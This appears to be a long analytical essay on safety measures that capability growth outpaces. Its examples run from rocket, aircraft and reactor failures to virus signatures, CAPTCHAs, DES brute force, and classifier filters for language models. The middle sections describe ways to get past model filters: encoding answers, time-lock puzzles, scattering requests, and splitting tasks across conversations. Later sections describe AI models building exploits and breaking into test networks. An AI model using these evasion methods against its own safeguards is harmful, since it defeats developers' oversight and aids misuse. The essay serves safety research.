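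How much the FAA knew is in dispute. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the agency many times about MCAS's wider operating range, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded system in test flights. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or an early safety assessment to describe the expansion. Boeing also never gave the FAA the result of the 10-second simulator test, because no rule specifically required it to. The FAA could have known that MCAS had been expanded without knowing how much depended on pilots reacting quickly.

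### Nuclear containment in the 1960s

American nuclear regulators faced a similar problem half a century earlier, and they found it before an accident did.

A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this decay heat can melt the core. The last line of defence in early plants was the containment building, a strong shell meant to keep the radioactive material inside even if the core melted. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* cites a 1957 estimate that a sudden loss of coolant could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if emergency cooling and containment both failed.

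*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the US nuclear regulator, describes how experts lost confidence in the containment building as the last line of defence. Reactors were growing quickly, and the second unit at Indian Point, near New York, would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, three times as much as the first. Larger reactors produce more decay heat, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. This reduced the safety margin, because a building's ability to absorb heat and pressure depends partly on its volume. If power triples while volume only doubles, each megawatt has a third less space. Molten fuel could also burn through the concrete floor, a scenario that became known as the "China syndrome", or set off an explosion that broke the building open.

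The warning came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). David Okrent, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, was one of its most persistent members. In 1965, he had pressed General Electric on what would happen if the steel vessel around a reactor core burst. A company representative suggested that containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

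In the summer of 1966, with Okrent as chairman, the committee considered a third reactor at Dresden, Illinois. It was identical to one the AEC had already approved, and one member expected an easy review. But when the committee asked what a melted core would do to the plant, neither the utility nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer. The committee delayed Dresden and Indian Point until the manufacturers had improved their emergency cooling systems, which flood or spray the core with water after a pipe breaks. Westinghouse also proposed a "core catcher" under the Indian Point reactor to intercept molten fuel, but did not treat it as a proven safeguard.

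No accident had prompted these questions. That October, two pieces of metal broke loose in the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Designers had installed the pieces to make a melted core less dangerous. But Fermi was a small reactor of a different type, and Walker judges that the accident had little influence on the debate.

Okrent and his colleagues wanted the AEC to make emergency cooling more reliable and to find designs that could survive a melted core if the cooling failed. The AEC concentrated on the cooling. It persuaded the committee to hold back a strongly worded letter, and it set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Ergen's report of October 1967 acknowledged publicly that a melted core might breach containment, but it concluded that existing emergency cooling was reliable enough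 to keep the core from melting. The AEC's regulatory staff disagreed with that conclusion because they thought the test data were inadequate.

Containment had been an independent barrier, expected to hold if emergency cooling failed. In a large reactor, however, a failure of emergency cooling could now cause containment to fail too.

### The missing tests and the dispute over cooling

Regulators now depended on a layer that nobody had tried at full scale. According to a history by the Idaho National Laboratory, no safety test anywhere had covered a loss of coolant in a large reactor. The AEC had planned a small test reactor, LOFT, for this kind of accident and hoped to have it ready by 1965, but by early 1970 the agency expected the main experiments to begin in late 1974. Walker attributes the delay to poor management by the contractor, a redesign, stricter quality standards and tight budgets.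 The AEC also cut safety research on existing reactor types while spending more on a new type, the fast breeder.

In late 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of the water flowed out through the break that had caused the loss of coolant. At Oak Ridge, researchers found that the metal tubes around the fuel could become brittle well below the 2,700°F that manufacturers considered safe, for example after two minutes at 2,500°F.

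The Idaho tests were a rough guide to real plants. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the water had one loop instead of two to four. This made it easier for the water to miss the core. The tests showed that the calculations behind emergency cooling could be badly wrong, but not that the cooling would fail in a real reactor.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. The following month, the AEC issued interim rules that capped the temperature of the fuel tubes at 2,300°F in an accident. Manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the coolant was still escaping would be lost. To comply, some plants would have to reduce their power, by about 2% at Indian Point and 7 or 8% at Turkey Point in Florida.

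The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, argued that emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licences. Many in the industry thought the AEC was already worrying too much about unlikely accidents. Some scientists at Oak Ridge privately doubted that the new temperature limit was low enough. After two years of public hearings, the AEC issued new requirements in December 1973. Walker concludes that the technical problems eventually proved solvable, but that the AEC had damaged its own credibility by hiding the test results and then rushing out rules to calm the public.

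### Who checked the assumption

| | Ariane 5 | Boeing 737 MAX | Large reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Horizontal velocity built up faster | MCAS could move the stabiliser further and act at lower speeds | Decay heat grew faster than containment volume |
| Assumption | The horizontal bias would stay small | Pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement | Containment would hold even if the core melted |
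| Who knew of it | The project partners, but not outside reviewers | Boeing, which did not give the FAA its slowest test result | Reactor experts in general |
| Who checked it after the change | Nobody | Boeing, in a simulator without the other alarms | The advisory committee, before the new plants were built |

The Ariane engineers could also have calculated their threshold, since they knew the predicted trajectory and the largest number that 16 bits can hold, but nobody compared the two. The reactor problem came to light early partly because every new plant needed a permit and the application stated its power, so reviewers saw each increase. The advisory committee was also freer to ask awkward questions than the AEC's regulatory staff, who had to weigh safety improvements against the agency's commitment to developing nuclear power. Even so, an identical reactor had received a permit the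 year before, which suggests that the discovery owed a good deal to Okrent and his colleagues.

The MCAS threshold was harder to calculate because pilots' reaction times vary. Boeing's figure of 4 seconds described a typical response, but safety depended on the slowest responses. The company could have estimated how slow those would be by testing a range of airline pilots with a false sensor reading and all the alarms it would cause.

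## Filters that work from a list of forbidden things

The safety layers on Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX depended on assumptions that their designers had not written down or had not tested properly. Many other layers depend on an explicit list. An antivirus program may store fragments of code from known viruses, and a chatbot's filter may store banned words. In this approach, called enumeration, designers list the dangers they know about, and the layer blocks whatever matches the list and lets everything else through.

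A list of forbidden things works well while the dangers are few and slow to change, but less well when attackers, or the system itself, can produce new dangers faster than anyone can add them to the list. An allowlist lets through only approved items. This stops unknown dangers but also unfamiliar things that are harmless, so few people would accept an allowlist for their email or for a chatbot.

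### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a general limit on regulation, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His regulators include a thermostat that keeps a water bath between 36 and 37°C and an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level. Each is meant to keep the outcome within a small acceptable set despite disturbances, and Ashby's law limits how small that set can be.

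Suppose something can leave the hand of a clock at any of the 12 hours, and a regulator can turn the hand back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 hours. Each hour needs a different turn to bring the hand back to 12, so the regulator can do this from only four of the 12 hours.

| Position after the disturbance | Turned back by | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 hours | 12 |
| 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 hours | 4 |
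| 8, 9, 10 or 11 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 hours | 8 |

The regulator reduces 12 possible outcomes to 3, and no strategy can do better. A given response leads to a given outcome from only one disturbance, so four responses can bring at most four disturbances to the same outcome. In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

If the disturbances double to 24 and the regulator stays the same, the minimum number of outcomes rises from 3 to 6. A regulator that must always produce the same outcome would need 24 responses.

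The formula assumes that each disturbance needs its own response, which is often untrue. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference article, gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by either speeding up or slowing down its random movements. In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls Ashby's idea a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general law may overlook good options. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) extend the law to people supervising AI agents. The same objection applies there, because a supervisor who can stop an agent does not need a separate response to every mistake.

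Blocking works against every danger, so a filter needs only enough information to tell dangerous items from harmless ones. If the filter works from a list, the entries on that list are all the information it has.

### Virus signatures

A virus signature is a string of code that an antivirus program looks for in other programs. The computer scientist Fred Cohen described a simple one in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). His example virus makes 1234567 the first line of every program it infects. A modified run command checks for that line and refuses to run any program that has it. This stops the virus every time, but an attacker who learns of the check can change the line to 123456 and get past it.

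Cohen also described a virus that changes its own code. Each time it copies itself, it may insert a random, useless statement after any of its real instructions. Every copy does the same damage but has different code. Twenty possible insertion points allow more than a million patterns, even before counting the different statements that could go in each place.

A cleverer detector might work out what a program does and ignore how its code happens to read. Cohen proved that no such detector can be right about every program:

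1. Suppose that a program called D can examine any program and always say correctly whether it is a virus.
2. An attacker writes a program, CV, that starts by running D on CV itself.
3. If D's answer is "virus", CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D's answer is "not a virus", CV infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
5. D gives a wrong answer about CV in both cases, so a detector that is always right cannot exist.

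Watching how programs behave does not avoid the problem. Cohen points out that viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs, and that a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable code) counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself.

The proof shows that no detector can be perfect, but not how many errors a detector must make. A detector that blocks every program would never miss a virus, and Cohen suggests accepting some false alarms and some misses. The proof applies equally to simple and sophisticated viruses, so it can't explain why a list that worked one year fails the next. It is more useful to ask how easily attackers can produce variants.

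### Code that changes with every copy

*On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) measured this for shellcode, the code an attacker injects into a running program through a security flaw. Attackers can encrypt shellcode with a new key each time, so only a short decoder, typically 30 to 50 bytes, has to remain readable. Tools called polymorphic engines vary the decoder as well.

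The researchers ran one piece of shellcode through each of six engines 10,000 times and scored how varied the decoders were, with 1 meaning as varied as random data. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91. The CLET engine scored 0.63, but all its decoders contained the same 9-byte string, which would make a good signature. The strongest engine, ADMmutate, left only a 4-byte trace. That is too short to make a useful signature, because a particular 4-byte string appears by chance about once in every 4 billion bytes of random data, and a fast network connection can carry that much in under a minute.

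Song and colleagues then combined the two engines, using ADMmutate to hide CLET's decoder. The 9-byte signature had matched every CLET decoder in the sample, but the improved attacking tool made the unchanged signature useless. This was a laboratory result. Antivirus companies keep updating their lists, so in practice their protection depends on whether they can add signatures as quickly as attackers produce variants.

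To find out how many decoders might exist, the researchers ran a computer search for 10-byte sequences that rewrite nearby code, as a decoder must. The search found about two million in several weeks, with no sign that the supply was running out. The researchers concluded that nobody could list every decoder, and estimated that covering 30-byte decoders would take on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures. That figure overestimates the number of real decoders because it counts every possible 30-byte string. The two million sequences are also a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁴ possible 10-byte strings. Still, the search shows that decoders are far too numerous and varied for a short list.

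Song and colleagues recommend modelling normal traffic instead and treating anything unusual as suspect. Attackers can adapt to this too. In a simulation, about 200 bytes of padding made malicious code statistically similar to normal traffic, although the researchers had given their engine an exact profile of normal traffic. They suggest defenders keep such profiles secret.

Signatures are still useful against reused attacks. They take little computation to check, and a long one rarely matches a harmless program. Many polymorphic engines carried the same shellcode from one well-known early article, which suggests that attackers often prefer disguising old code to writing new code. A signature can also describe a security flaw rather than a particular attack, which lets it match many different attacks on that flaw, but defenders must first know about the flaw.

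### From banned words to safety training

Filters for language models face a similar problem, except that the model itself can produce the variants. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic filters, which look for patterns such as banned words, from semantic filters, which try to judge meaning and usually rely on a second language model. A syntactic filter may be enough for a model that can only answer in plain English. If the model can also translate, paraphrase and write in code, it can express the same forbidden content in many forms not on the list, even if the user is no more skilled than before.

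Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It should in principle cover more than a list, because the model can apply what it learned to new cases. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) gave two reasons why users could still get past it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. One was competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe.

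The other reason, mismatched generalisation, is more directly related to capability growth. Developers trained models on an enormous range of text but gave them much less safety training. A model could therefore understand a harmful request in a form that its safety training had not covered, and it might answer. To that extent, safety training worked like a list of examples. Giving a model new abilities without extending its safety training would widen the gap between the requests it can understand and those its safety training covers.

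That account describes models now several generations old, but the idea has lasted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested a newer model with combinations of attack techniques, on the theory that a model can resist each technique separately but fail when they are combined. The paper reports that its results support mismatched generalisation.

### Can a weaker filter judge a stronger model?

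Two groups of researchers have argued that some filters must fail however well people build them. Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that tries to block all harmful programs faces this problem. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they offer a second argument about filters that check only a model's output:

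1. A harmful text is still harmful in code if the user can decode it.
2. The model can apply any code that the user describes.
3. The filter has no information about which code the user has chosen.
4. Any harmless-looking output could therefore be a harmful text in code, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

Shifting the letters of KNIFE forward by 17, 4, 22, 21 and 25 places in the alphabet gives BREAD. A filter that receives only BREAD cannot rule out that the user will turn it back into KNIFE.

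The second step was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes in long calculations. Glukhov and colleagues noted that a model could overcome this with a tool for running programs. The argument can therefore start to apply to a system as its capability grows. The third step is easier to challenge, because a filter that also receives the user's prompt may find the code described there.

The researchers also explain that a user can get around even a filter that judges every text correctly, by asking for harmless parts in separate conversations and assembling them into something harmful. They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and monitoring of users.

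*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a filter has less computing power than the model it protects. Its main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside the puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. If the puzzle takes ten seconds to solve, a model that can spend thirty seconds will find the request, but a filter that must decide within one second cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

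The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this by arguing that if a filter were as powerful as the model, people could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make the filter itself safe.
- The filter has no access to the model's internal workings while it is in use.
- Time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve quickly as cryptographers believe.
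- The model responds to hidden requests of this kind. The researchers construct such a model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived.

A separate result covers filters that check both the prompt and the answer. Even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail if the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan. This proof also uses a specially constructed model, along with a specially constructed standard of harm.

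Ball and colleagues respond to the objection that their results are contrived by noting that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work for every possible model. But the theorems show only that some models defeat such filters, and they provide little information about how often a filter will fail on the models people actually use. The theorems' first assumption is also less plausible than it looks, because checking an answer can take much less ability than producing it.

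### Anthropic's learned classifiers

The best evidence on how filters perform in practice comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that learn from written rules. The rules, called a constitution, list permitted and forbidden categories. For example, they permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples for each category, which are then translated, reworded and disguised with known attack techniques. The researchers then train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as they are written, so that the second can stop an answer partway through.

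A classifier trained on a set of rules still works from a list, but one of categories instead of individual phrases. It can recognise a forbidden request in wording that nobody has listed, but it has no training on kinds of danger that the rules leave out.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, the first a prototype that favoured safety over convenience. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, but none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about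 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unfit for everyday use.

The second version had improved training and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests on attack methods left out of its training, the protected model blocked more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model with safety training alone. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and it needed 23.7% more computing. So a filter can be useful without refusing nearly half of all requests, but this version did not go through the same large test with human attackers.

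*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in further testing, attackers got past the separate prompt and answer classifiers by scattering a request through a longer text, or by having the model answer in language that looked harmless without the prompt. The second method exploits the gap that Glukhov and colleagues had described. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks each answer together with its prompt.

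The final system adds a probe, a simple calculation that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. The probe screens all traffic with almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Because it uses the model's internal activity, Ball and colleagues' assumption that a filter has no access to the model's internal workings does not apply to it. The errors of the probe and an external classifier also overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, so the combination comes closer to the independence that defence in depth needs.

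Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
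| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the first system. The evidence that the final system is the safest is weaker. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the final system's 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

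Test results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert attackers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A filter's record against one group of attackers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand others who are more skilled or who keep adapting to it.

Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently harder to get past, so developers can strengthen a filter as they strengthen the model. But some of the current protection comes from the damage that jailbreaks do to a model's abilities. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. A more capable model could lose just as much ability and still give dangerous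 help, even if the filter caught the same share of attacks.

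## Protection that rests on what an attacker or an AI cannot yet do

A filter works partly because most people lack the skill to get past it. The attackers who found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers needed expertise, automated tools and considerable effort, and few people can supply all three. Much of computer security also relies on defences that can be broken, but that hardly anyone is able to break.

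Friction makes an attack slow or costly but not impossible. A bicycle lock is an example, because a thief with the right tool can cut it in minutes. A hard barrier is protection whose guarantee doesn't depend on the other side's skill or patience. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key, comes close to being one. Any message of that length could have produced the coded text, so more computing power doesn't help an eavesdropper.

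An inability argument is a case that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, rather than because of anything in its surroundings. Inability arguments and friction are weak in the same way, because their safety margin depends on the limits of an AI or an attacker, and those limits can change while the safety layer stays the same.

### The 56-bit key

In 1977 the United States adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for government and commercial data. Its keys are 56 bits long, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. An attacker who has a coded message and some idea of its contents can try every key in turn, a method called brute force.

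That same year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that could try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated that it would cost $20 million, or roughly $5,000 per key found over five years of use. The National Bureau of Standards, which had issued the cipher, thought such a machine would cost more and take much longer to develop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine in 1998.

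| Machine | Cost | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1977 | $20 million | 20 hours |
| Michael Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 7 hours |
| The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine, 1998 | Under $250,000 | About 9 days |

The 1998 machine found the DES key to a contest message in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. DES comes closer to meeting the four conditions for an outgrown safety layer than any of the accidents in earlier sections. The cipher had worked for two decades, nobody had weakened it, and a campaign group could not have afforded to break it at 1977 computing prices. It falls short only because the growth was in the attacker's equipment rather than in the system that DES protected.

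People could see this failure coming because brute force follows a simple rule. Each added bit doubles the number of keys and so doubles the work. If attackers' computing power per dollar doubles every T years, then:

extra years of protection = T × extra bits

If T is 2 years, moving from a 56-bit key to a 128-bit key adds 144 years. The United States adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001 to succeed DES, and its shortest key is 128 bits.

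The rule also means that the forecast can tolerate large errors in the estimated price. Diffie and Hellman's estimate looks too low in hindsight, since the 1998 machine cost 80 times less than their design but ran 11 times slower, an improvement of only about sevenfold in 21 years. But even a tenfold error in the price amounts to 3.3 doublings, which would move the threshold by less than seven years, a shift that a government could have planned around.

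DES also failed gradually. The richest governments could afford to break it first, then large companies, and finally a small charity. Asking who could afford to break DES was therefore more useful than asking whether it could be broken.

### When a better method arrives

The forecast for DES assumed that attackers would keep trying keys one by one. A better method of attack can eliminate a safety margin in days, even if that margin would have lasted decades against faster hardware alone.

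HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team designed it to stay secure against quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice.

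HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they hadn't established whether finding one was feasible. Mythos Preview found one. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction of 26 bits, or a factor of about 67 million. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, hardware improvements alone would have taken 52 years to give an attacker the same advantage.

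The attack still takes exponential time, so larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, and longer keys would restore the lost security. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and doubling the key length would remove much of that.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), judged that HAWK would now very likely not become a standard. He noted that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and instead extended well-known tools that somebody had finally applied thoroughly. On this reading, HAWK survived two years of review partly because few people had the time and training to examine it. A record of surviving review depends on how good the reviewers were, so it becomes weaker evidence of security when a much more persistent reviewer arrives.

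Green expects public-key schemes, which include digital signatures, to be more exposed than ciphers such as AES. Public-key schemes need a mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and that structure gives an attacker something to exploit. AES instead scrambles data in a deliberately messy way. Mythos Preview made an attack on AES 200 to 800 times faster, but only on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and more encrypted messages than an attacker could collect.

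The HAWK attack does not affect NIST's other candidates or lattice cryptography in general, according to Anthropic. Longer keys can also make up for it, but they would help much less against some other advances. One example would be an attack on another scheme that ran in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the key length n increases. If the work were n to the power log₂ n, a typical quasi-polynomial formula, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, compared with 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² for brute force.

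Cryptographic schemes were being broken suddenly before AI cryptanalysis. An attack that took about an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, another candidate in NIST's search for quantum-resistant schemes. AI has changed how many people and machines can look for such breaks. Cryptographers can forecast how fast a known method will become easier to run, but they have no comparable way to forecast when a new one will appear.

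### Tests that only humans could pass

CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, are defined by what programs cannot yet do. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, defined one as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs cannot. They thought either outcome would be useful, because a test that programs couldn't pass would protect websites, and a program that passed it would mean that a hard problem in AI had been solved.

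In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that read 92% of the images in EZ-Gimpy, a CAPTCHA that Yahoo used. Designers responded by distorting the letters more heavily, which kept them ahead for some years. In 2014 Google researchers reported that a neural network they had trained to read house numbers could also solve the hardest distorted text in Google's reCAPTCHA system with 99.8% accuracy. By then Google was moving to puzzles that ask people to pick out photographs of things such as traffic lights. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues solved all of those puzzles with a standard image-recognition model (*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*).

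Making CAPTCHAs harder stopped working because people also struggle with harder puzzles. Andrew Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had about 1,400 people solve the kinds of puzzles that popular websites used. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50 to 84% of the time, while published programs took less than a second and were nearly always right. A CAPTCHA has to be easier for people than for programs, so once programs did better, any puzzle hard enough to stop them would also stop most customers.

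Even at their best, CAPTCHAs only made spamming more expensive. By 2010 a spammer could pay people in low-wage countries about $1 to solve a thousand of them. That price kept out anyone whose spam earned less, which was probably most of the protection CAPTCHAs gave. Plesner and colleagues also found that reCAPTCHA relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide whether a visitor was human. The visible puzzle had become a small part of the check, and websites had shifted to evidence that does not depend on programs being bad at recognizing images.

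### Tedious defences and tireless attackers

Software contains mistakes, some of which an attacker can use. Turning one into a working attack, called an exploit, often takes many fiddly steps, and software makers add defences that make those steps harder. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well those defences hold up against a model that can keep working through tedious steps.

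Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, another layer of protection that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Engineers at the company with no formal security training could ask the model for an exploit in the evening and have one by morning.

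Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which protect mainly through friction could lose much of their value against attackers who use models such as Mythos Preview. Suppose a defence forces an expert to spend 120 hours on an exploit, at $150 an hour. The $18,000 cost would deter attackers who expect to gain less. Mythos Preview built a complicated exploit from known flaws in Linux in under a day and for under $2,000. At that price, the same defence would deter only attackers who expect to gain less than $2,000.

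They name two techniques, KASLR and W^X, as examples of hard barriers that remain important. KASLR places the kernel, the core of the operating system, at a random position in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where to aim. W^X prevents any region of memory from being both writable and executable, which stops an attacker from inserting code and running it. Yet the same assessment describes several ways around KASLR. In one Linux attack, Mythos Preview used one flaw to find the kernel's location and others to take control of the machine. An attack it built against FreeBSD, another operating system, ran pieces of code already in memory in a new order, which is the standard way around W^X.

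Each technique blocks one move completely, but neither is a hard barrier in the strict sense, because an attacker can still find another flaw that makes that move unnecessary. Both are more useful than defences that are only tedious to get past, because patience alone won't defeat them. They also protect more in combination. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit because the kernel's combined defences stopped every attempt. It succeeded only in local attacks, where a user with limited rights takes over the whole machine.

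Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model, Mythos Preview, looking formidable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, while others pointed out that a rival model, GPT-5.5, had similar scores on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Similar scores make Mythos Preview less special, but they hardly help defenders, because defences that rely on friction weaken faster when several companies' models can work through the tedious steps.

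### Good practice and a hardened network

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, took a calmer view in November 2026. It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency also said none of the weaknesses involved were new and established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect.

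This is compatible with Anthropic's warning. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an attacker can now find in minutes. An organisation with such a weakness was unknowingly relying on friction, because its only protection was that nobody had bothered to look. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the danger came from vulnerabilities that people had "tolerated for far too long". Good practice largely means removing such vulnerabilities.

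The NCSC's statement described the attacks that had happened, many of them by people using cheap open models. It could not show what the strongest models would do to an organisation that had followed the advice. A week later, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave a first answer. It was published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds practice networks called cyber ranges to test what models can break into. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy is a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

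AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. The target was also a test network rather than a company network monitored by staff. Still, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the agency now considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, though the agency's advice is the same as before with shorter deadlines.

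Past attacks are a late indicator of the capability level at which a protection fails. Attackers use easy methods when those work, and while many organisations are careless, they have little reason to try harder methods on careful ones. A low rate of break-ins among careful organisations may mean that their defences are strong, or only that nobody with a strong model has attacked them yet.

### The inability argument, premise by premise

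For an AI developer, the question is reversed. It wants to show that its own system could not carry out a serious attack, or help somebody build a weapon, even with every restriction removed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what that takes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Their standard inability argument has six premises:

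1. A red team, meaning people who try to find ways to make the system cause harm, has identified strategies that users or the AI itself could follow.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins such that a system which fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of how to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
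5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as the developer deploys it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies compared with the users and the AI.

One proxy task is to set up an account on an online marketplace for small jobs, which stands in for surviving and making money on the internet. A system that can't do this presumably can't run a criminal business.

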